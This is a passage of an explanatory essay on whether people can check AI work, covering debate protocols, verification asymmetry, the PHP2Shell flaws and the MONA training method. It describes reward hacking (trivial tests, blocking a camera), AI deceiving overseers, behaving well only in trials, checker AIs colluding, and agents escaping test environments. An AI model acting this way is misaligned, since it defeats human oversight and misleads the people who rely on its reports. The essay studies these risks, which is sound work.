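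Sampling can sometimes help instead. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, prove that a checker can question a single untrusted prover efficiently if the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong judgements. The basic idea is to spot-check the judgements, because if more than 1% are wrong, 300 random checks will find at least one error about 95% of the time.

If the conclusion depends on every judgement, no efficient method of checking it works in general. A long contract, which Chen and colleagues use as an example of work that takes a lot of effort to check, may be one of these cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

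### Two debaters and a weak judge

Another way to help a weak checker is to have two strong agents argue. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a setup in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and each agent learns to win the debate.

In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of any of these points. If Alaska were the best answer, Alice could defeat every alternative, so her success would be evidence that nothing is better.

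Irving and colleagues prove that perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE before a polynomial-time judge in a polynomial number of turns. Such debates probably can't settle who wins at chess on arbitrarily large boards, because a win may take exponentially many moves.

The following debate is a small version of their example about counting primes. Alice claims that eight receipts add up to 127, and the judge has time to look at only one. The receipts are for 12, 7, 30, 5, 18, 9, 22 and 14, so the true total is 117.

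| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts 1–8 total 127 | 54 + 73 | The 73 |
| Receipts 5–8 total 73 | 27 + 46 | The 46 |
| Receipts 7–8 total 46 | 22 + 24 | The 24 |

The judge looks at receipt 8, sees 14 instead of 24, and rules against Alice. Alice couldn't have avoided this by splitting the total differently, because if her two parts don't add up to the total, the judge notices, and if they do, at least one of them is false. With a million receipts, the debate would need only 20 splits.

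*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which Alice writes out the whole calculation and Bob points to one wrong step. Here she would write the running totals 12, 19, 49, 54, 72, 81, 103 and 127. Bob would point to the last one, and the judge would check only that 103 + 14 is 117, not 127. If the calculation consists of about a million simple operations on single bits, the judge has to read 23 bits. This figure measures only how much the judge reads, and in practice a person may take a long time to understand one step.

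If Bob finds nothing wrong, the judge has to trust that Bob was able and willing to find mistakes. Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They compare debate to watching two copies of AlphaZero finish a game of Go, where even a novice can see who won. But one game between two copies can't reveal a weakness that both share. Two copies of KataGo could have played many games without either building the rings that beat KataGo.

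### Making honesty affordable

Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. For some questions, an honest debater would need an exponential amount, which no real AI has.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. They formalised one of their main theorems in Lean.

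This only works if the debaters can spell out their reasoning in steps that people could check, given enough time. For a large piece of software, the AI would have to explain how and why every part works. AlphaGo's network rated moves without producing such an argument, so a judge would have had no steps to check.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debate is much shorter if Alice expands only the parts that Bob disputes, as she did with the receipts. But Bob has to know which part to dispute. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a liar can exploit this. Researchers call it the obfuscated arguments problem.

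Suppose Alice claims in a debate with Bob that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A fast test tells both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which, so if he guesses, he picks a true claim nine times out of ten. Alice can then split that range in the same way. She usually wins even though both debaters know she is wrong.

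*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by changing Bob's task. He estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the false one. In this example, he can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true, which is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime.

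Alice then has to pick a claim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Suppose she bets that 90% is too low. If she is guessing, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other. Her average gain is zero, so she can no longer benefit from a flaw that neither of them can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can make suitable estimates with only somewhat more computation than Alice uses, if she splits each claim into a small number of parts.

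However, the method also rejects some correct arguments. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about the conclusion. For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that that many are wrong is at most 4%.

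A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two fail together, the proof is certain to contain an error. Bob could therefore defeat a correct proof by expressing a little doubt about each step, unless Alice found a more stable argument for the same result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the method can't distinguish true conclusions from false ones when the argument is unstable.

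Their own work also shows how hard it can be to check a proof. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. According to the corrected version of July 2026, three of its authors found and fixed the mistake.

### Can people judge research they couldn't do?

These theorems can't settle whether people could check an AI's work in medicine or AI safety research, so the argument relies more on experience. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, believes checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. An average computer scientist can recognise an important idea that she couldn't have had herself. A customer can test a chip by running programs on it, without knowing how to build one.

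The AI safety researcher John Wentworth disputes that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. One of his examples is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. Christiano answers that customers don't have to judge every program, because they can send back one they can't assess and ask for a clearer one. This answer holds as long as a clearer version exists and the customers notice that they haven't understood the first one.

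They also discussed software security, where Wentworth thought that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure. Christiano agreed that security is hard to verify, but said that a specific hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it. He asked for an example of one that is still hard to confirm after it is found. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Christiano answered that he had looked at some entries from a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once someone pointed it out. He suggested looking for problems that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred, which seems a fair way to test the question.

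The two positions are partly compatible. The claim that a piece of code has a security hole resembles a claim in NP, because a working attack proves it. Claiming that the code has no holes is more like claiming that no shorter route exists. Fixing one hole after another improves the code but doesn't prove that none remain. Marro and colleagues, who had AI models criticise each other's answers, note that some fields lack even the first kind of proof. On questions of taste, for example, there may be no specific error to point to.

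### Air conditioners with one hose

Wentworth's best-known everyday example, from *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, is a portable air conditioner that Amazon customers rated 4.7 out of 5 stars. Its single hose blows heated air from the room out of the window, so warm air from outside leaks in to replace it. Customers feel the cold air from the front of the machine and don't notice the warm air coming in elsewhere.

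Unlike the medieval observer, who lacks the physics to see the point of an air conditioner, these shoppers know what the machine is for and could understand the flaw after a short explanation, but they don't know what to pay attention to.

Christiano doubted that the flaw mattered so much. Wentworth reports in *Preregistration* that Christiano pointed to the product-testing site Wirecutter, which had found little difference between air conditioners with one hose and those with two. Wentworth then ran his own test and concluded in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* that two hoses worked about twice as well as one, though with a large margin of error.

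If he is right, many buyers and some professional testers missed an important flaw. But one person found it by thinking about the airflow and confirmed it with a home experiment, which is much easier than designing and manufacturing an air conditioner. The experiment doesn't prove that the buyers chose badly, because that depends on the price and inconvenience of a second hose.

### Easier and easy enough

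In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) extends the argument to most of the things in his house. He expects that if he researched any of them closely, he would find flaws he would have paid to avoid. He therefore doubts that people can safely delegate AI safety research to AI.

Several people replied that this is a different claim. A buyer who misses a flaw in a chair can still judge the chair far more easily than she could build one. So Christiano's comparison can be right even if people often check badly, as Wentworth claims. But Wentworth has a strong answer on safety. If an AI is safe only when it has a certain property, and people can't check that property, being able to check everything else doesn't help them much. His examples include whether an AI is strategically deceiving people and whether it is secretly building another AI.

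Wentworth also argues that most practical problems aren't in NP. To choose the best fridge for his long-term values, he would need an exact test of those values, which he can't write. One reply explains that complexity theory is of little use here because the obstacle is that nobody has said what a program should compute, not that the computation would take too much computing power. Even a formally verified proof that one fridge is best wouldn't help him if he couldn't tell whether the proof described his values correctly.

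### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. The best tasks for training have answers that everyone agrees on, and a program can check many attempts at them within seconds. The program's scores closely follow the quality of the attempts, and it can rank them instead of only passing or failing them.

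Wei's evidence for his law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed for it, along with problems like those given to AlphaEvolve. This supports part of the law. But he also notes that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular unless it is easy to check. Popular benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about how AI does on tasks that are hard to check, and testing the law requires comparing those tasks with easy-to-check ones.

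Wei accepts that checking a solution isn't always easier than finding it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it. Someone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. People can sometimes do the hard part of checking beforehand, for example by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests.

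One of his examples is less convincing. He says that engineers take years to build a site like Instagram, whereas any layperson can quickly see whether it works. But a layperson can see only that the pages load and the buttons respond, and may have no idea whether the site leaks private messages. An AI trained on that check learns to build sites that appear to work. Training a chat model on human approval has the same problem, because it can reward convincing mistakes.

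### What makes checking easy or hard

People mostly agree about the easy and hard extremes, and the cases in dispute differ in a few practical respects.

| Work to check | Is the goal exact? | Can the checker see all the consequences? | Can a dishonest producer hide a flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors of a number | Yes | Yes, by multiplying | No |
| A chess move | Yes | Only as far as she can calculate | Yes |
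| An air conditioner | Partly | No, because warm air leaks in unnoticed | Yes |
| A contractor's code | Partly | Only for the inputs she tests | Yes |
| A new diet | Partly | Only after years | Yes |

If the goal isn't exact, more computing power doesn't help, because neither a program nor a debater can determine what counts as a mistake. Wentworth thinks writing an exact specification for software usually takes at least as much work as writing the software. An inexact goal can still be good enough when failure is obvious, such as when a water bottle leaks.

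Hidden or delayed consequences cause trouble even if the goal is exact and everyone is honest. Wentworth describes a product that works only if 100 workers each do their part correctly. If each worker succeeds 99% of the time, the product works only 37% of the time. It's easy to see that the product failed, but not who made the mistake. Similarly, one error in a proof with 100 essential steps invalidates the proof.

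Deception matters most when people check only part of the work. Honest mistakes fall in places unrelated to how the checker looks for them, so a random sample gives a fair idea of how common they are. A dishonest producer needs only one flaw and can put it where the checker is least likely to look. A certificate removes this advantage, because nobody can make the wrong factors multiply to the right number.

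When a solution has no certificate, the best substitute is a second AI that looks for flaws. This AI must be both able to find flaws and willing to report them. If both AIs would benefit from the same deception, the second one's failure to report a flaw is no evidence that the work is sound.

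## Whether understanding a decisive action afterwards comes too late

A chess player who loses to an engine can replay the game, find out what she missed and play again. Kasparov's fans noticed a possible draw only after he had resigned the second game against Deep Blue, but he still had four games to play. Outside games, some actions allow no second attempt. If one does irreversible harm, explaining it later can't help the people it harmed.

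An explanation arrives in time only if

N + E + R < H

- N is the time until somebody notices the action.
- E is the time they then need to explain it.
- R is the time they need to respond.
- H is the time from the action until nobody can undo the harm.

Suppose a bank can recall a fraudulent transfer up to 24 hours after it is made. If the bank notices the transfer after 6 hours, spends 10 working out what happened and needs 4 to recall the money, it finishes within 20 hours and the customer gets the money back. But if the thief makes the transfer on a Friday evening and nobody looks at the account until Sunday, it is too late to recall the money, however quickly the bank then works.

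The bank could also freeze all outgoing payments before it knows how the thief got in. A response like this removes E from the sum, which helps a lot because explaining is often the slowest part, as it was with the Riemann proof.

Sometimes N alone is longer than H, and an agent can cause this without being stronger. KataGo usually detected the rings too late to save its stones, even though the program attacking it was weak at Go.

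### Yudkowsky's claim about checkable outputs

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to an AI powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He argues that people can't use such an AI safely by asking it for a plan and checking the plan before carrying it out, because no output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to do the job. If people couldn't have devised the plan themselves, it relies on facts they don't know, so they can't trace all its effects. He adds that they couldn't guarantee that a plan was safe even if it came from an equally intelligent person who wanted to fool them.

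Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put more weight on the lack of a second attempt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can learn from their mistakes only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but their methods have to work after that point, on an AI that differs from everything they tested. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

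The argument combines several claims, and a person can accept some of them without the rest:

- One action, or one short series of actions, can do harm that nobody can undo.
- People can't recognise the danger beforehand.
- The harm becomes permanent before people can notice it and respond.
- No safer action would achieve enough.

Human extinction would be permanent, so understanding the action that caused it would come too late. But an AI would probably have to take many steps first, such as gaining money or access to equipment, and people could reverse most of these steps if they noticed them. An AI that expected interference would have a reason to make its early steps look harmless, so the claim that understanding comes too late depends on the AI deceiving people as well as on its power.

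The claim about speed depends on how far and how fast AI surpasses people. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* holds that an AI with human-like scientific ability would probably vastly outperform people, either at once or very quickly. H would then get shorter, while people would still notice and respond at a human pace. But fast thinking doesn't speed up everything an AI might need to do. An attack on software can take seconds, but building a factory takes time however clever the plan is.

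Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people can learn a lot from failures before the first attempt that really matters. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument if the earlier failures resemble the later ones. But repeated attempts don't guarantee a solution. KataGo's developer had as many attempts as he wanted, and new attackers still beat every repair that researchers tested.

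Yudkowsky's claim that nothing is both checkable and powerful is false if "powerful" just means important. People accepted the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within two days, most of them without understanding it. Proof-checking kernels could check the proof because "this algorithm runs in time 2^o(n)" is an exact statement. His claim is much more plausible for the plans he has in mind, since "this plan makes the world safe" is not exact enough to check that way.

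Even so, he considers one decisive output at a time. Checkable outputs could be important together even if none of them is decisive. For example, AI could write widely used software along with formal proofs that the software never misuses memory. Memory errors caused two flaws that put much of the web at risk in October 2026.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs more than 70% of websites, by some estimates. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a web server. They are far from the decisive actions Yudkowsky has in mind, but there is an unusually precise record of how fast people noticed, explained and responded to them.

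| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security firm Calif begins an AI-assisted audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI separately reports the same cause |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers leak |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
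| 21 October | PHP's developers release the fix, a day early |
| By 26 October | Attacks succeed on a researcher's decoy servers |

Explaining the main flaw took hardly any of this time. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer saw the first signs of it in 2024, when nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team considered several repairs, but one would have broken existing programs, another would have made servers easier to crash, and a third required changes to many extensions. The team needed consensus and couldn't reach it, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

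The AI-assisted audit supplied a working attack, which is a certificate that the flaw is dangerous because anyone can run it on a test server and see it succeed. Fixing the flaw then became the Foundation's top priority, but the fix still came 71 days after Calif's report, and R was by far the longest part of the sum.

People would have been much worse off if an attacker had found the same method on 11 August. The developers would have worked faster in an open emergency, but the attacker could have taken over each server almost immediately. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a log from a company that runs decoy servers, records an attack on 28 October in which the intruder was running commands 16 seconds after first contact. The owner of a real server could wipe it and reinstall everything, but could not take back stolen data.

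Secrecy gave the defenders their head start, which they nearly lost. Constantin (2026) recounts in *A structural failure* that the Foundation brought the release forward from 22 to 21 October after the leak. It didn't release the fix immediately because the people who package PHP for users hadn't finished, and many users would have had no easy way to install it.

Attackers can also use a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that new attack programs appeared within hours of the fix's release. The network company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and millions by late that day. For the same reason, Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, criticises Chainguard for shipping the fix to its customers early. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified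 the early release, but Barnes finds those reports unconvincing.

The mass break-ins that many people feared didn't happen in the first week. GreyNoise counted about 209,000 attempts on its decoys by 28 October and confirmed only two successes. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, says this is because the biggest web hosts had the fix before the public did and because the flaws were hard to exploit, which he puts down to luck. So for the web as a whole, people responded in time, because friendly researchers had found the attack at least 67 days before anyone recorded an attempt to use it.

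Understanding may have come too late for some networks. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls. Early explanations of such break-ins can also be wrong. The security firm Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October and withdrew the claim two days later, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

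The response wasn't finished either. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that by 19 November PHP's developers had patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix in October.

### How much warning defenders get

Two other flaws from 2026 show how much the warning time varies.

| Software | Date of fix or public warning | First reported attack |
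|---|---|---|
| cPanel, for managing websites | 28 April | About 64 days earlier |
| WordPress, for building websites | 17 July | About 90 minutes later |
| PHP | 21 October | 4 days earlier |

The cPanel date comes from one hosting company's chief executive, and webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) notes that it doesn't fully fit other public statements. If the date is right, attackers had two months when most owners of affected servers had no reason to look for a problem. No one has reported a similar hidden period for WordPress users, but University of Texas RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) points out that attacks began before most administrators had read the warning.

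Many organisations give themselves 7 or 30 days to install a critical fix. Riley reports that Amazon argues this deadline should now be measured in hours. In the WordPress case, a company that took 7 days would have been exposed for nearly all of that time, even if it installed the update without trying to explain anything first.

These cases measure the human side of the condition well, since people had to notice and respond much as they would to any attack. They are weaker evidence about H for a decisive action, because the attackers targeted individual servers and nobody has reported that any of them was a superhuman AI trying to do permanent damage.

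### Lattice cryptography and escaped agents

The next month, people had far more time. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, and Lean had checked the proofs. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

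A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* before the month ended. The panel found that the attack doesn't break the two US lattice-based standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to methods that resist quantum computers. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

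| Stage | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude finds the results | Before 30 November |
| Outside panel publishes its assessment | By 30 November |
| Anthropic publishes the papers | 30 November |
| NIST responds | 3 December |

The official response took three days, much less than H. The attack needs a quantum computer and doesn't break the standards even with one, so people can replace the methods gradually if somebody improves the attack.

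However, the time available depends on what the cryptography protects. A forged signature is useful only while people still accept that kind of signature, so replacing the method in time prevents the harm. But an eavesdropper can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it years later if the method fails. A new method can't protect the recorded copy, so it was already too late to prevent the harm once the message was recorded, before anybody knew of a problem.

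Anthropic also controlled the order of events, so outsiders could assess the results by the time everyone else learned of them. A hostile discoverer would have told nobody. N would then run from the first use of the attack until somebody noticed its effects, and a spy who only reads messages may leave no effects to notice.

The same difficulty affects tests of AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, after these acts had been detected, the European Commission was reportedly asking both companies how they contain their models. Nobody can intervene until an act is detected, so the important delay is the one between the act and its detection. Disclosed incidents probably make this delay look shorter than it is, because a company can disclose only what it has noticed.

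### Approving steps in advance

People who can't explain an action in time can try to check it before it happens. They hold the plan until they finish checking, so the deadline no longer limits how long they take. *MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train an AI so that it has little reason to pursue plans its overseer doesn't understand.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for rewards that arrive later. An AI can therefore learn a series of steps that ends in a high reward for reasons nobody intended, which researchers call multi-step reward hacking. MONA instead trains each step on

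immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The AI gains nothing in training from a later success that the overseer didn't expect.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning 1 point if the program passes. With thorough tests 60% of its programs pass, and with trivial tests they all do. Ordinary training therefore credits trivial tests with 1 point and thorough tests with an average of 0.6, so the model learns to write trivial tests. In MONA, whether the program later passes doesn't affect the reward for writing the tests. If the overseer rates thorough tests at 0.9 and trivial ones at 0.1, the model learns to write thorough tests.

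Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with a language model. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write easier tests, and its programs did worse on the real task than those of a model trained with MONA. In a simpler simulation, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It learned to block the camera so that it could push in more boxes under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

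These results support the idea in small settings where the researchers already knew what good behaviour looked like. The experiments didn't test whether an overseer can judge steps proposed by a much stronger agent. An overseer can still approve a single harmful step that looks good. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and argue that reward hacking within one step is easier to deal with.

The method also makes a stronger agent less useful. An overseer who followed Go tradition would probably have marked down AlphaGo's move 37, and an AI trained on such judgements would not be rewarded for proposing moves like it.

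### Reversible steps

People can carry out a small part of a plan and see what happens, as with a trial run of the medieval observer's air conditioner, instead of judging the plan beforehand.

Reversible steps also help people respond to somebody else's action. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) reports that 32 UK government services went offline in October 2026, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the fix. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) says many other sites did the same. Their owners didn't need to understand the flaws or know whether anyone had attacked them. They lost some hours of service and could switch the sites back on afterwards.

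Publishing information is irreversible. Calif deleted its video of the attack, but copies had already spread. Waiting can also be irreversible, because a site that stays online while its owner thinks may lose data.

A series of reversible steps can also lead to something irreversible. A hospital with three generators can safely switch one off for repairs. But if an agent has reasons to switch off each of them, and each request goes to a different manager, every manager may approve a step that looks safe and easy to reverse. Someone has to keep track of the combined effect of these steps.

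Harm also has to appear while people can still act on it. An agent that intends to deceive people can behave well in every trial and act differently once they can no longer stop it. Successful trials are good evidence that a machine works but much weaker evidence about the intentions of an agent that knows when people are testing it.

### Faster checking

AI can shorten the time it takes to notice and explain a decisive action. It found a way to exploit PHP that people had missed for two years, and it helped mathematicians check the Riemann proof. But the benefit depends on which step takes longest. Suppose people need 2 days to notice an attack, 10 to explain it and 20 to fix it. If AI explains it instantly, the total falls only from 32 days to 22.

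AI can also give people more to check. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team disclosed 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to test reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision. Thousands of organisations then have to install each fix.

If one AI is used to check another, people then have to trust the checker, unless it returns something they can confirm themselves, such as a working attack or a formal proof.

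### Resilience

A society can also make itself harder to damage. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for this resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), calling it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change.

If they are right, H is long for effects that depend on people adopting AI. An AI that could run hospitals better can't transform them until hospitals agree to use it. Attacks don't depend on such agreement. Attackers could break into PHP servers without the people running them adopting anything, and slow organisations delayed the defence.

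Resilience lengthens H and also limits the damage if people respond too late. An offline copy of a database lets its owner restore the data after an attack, a fire or a mistake, without having to predict which will happen. It doesn't help if somebody has copied the data. The agent in the argument about decisive actions might also look for the backups first, so evidence that a society recovers well from accidents only partly applies.

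### If nobody can recognise a good plan

If the strong form of uncontainability holds, people shown a stronger agent's best plan can't tell that it is good. In that case, the replies differ a great deal.

| Reply | How it helps | If people can't recognise good plans |
|---|---|---|
| Approve steps in advance | People check before the action | They have to reject the best plans or approve them blindly |
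| Take reversible steps | H gets longer | Still works if harm shows while people can undo it |
| Speed up checking with AI | N and E get shorter | Still works for results with a certificate; otherwise people have to trust the AI |
| Build resilience | H gets longer and the damage smaller | Still works against harms the defences cover |

Approval in advance is the only reply that loses its main purpose, but it may still keep people safe. An overseer who refuses whatever she doesn't understand only has to recognise that she doesn't understand it. This can fail too, because a misleading plan may seem clear, as single-hose air conditioners did to their buyers.

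Yudkowsky objects to a policy of refusing plans that overseers can't check. He argues that somebody else will build a dangerous AI, so people would need a powerful plan to prevent that. This objection depends on what other developers do, which overseers can't control by checking their own AI more carefully. Nobody would need the powerful plan if every developer capable of building such an AI refused the plans it couldn't check. If one of them didn't, the others would have to rely on noticing its actions early and on defences they had built beforehand.
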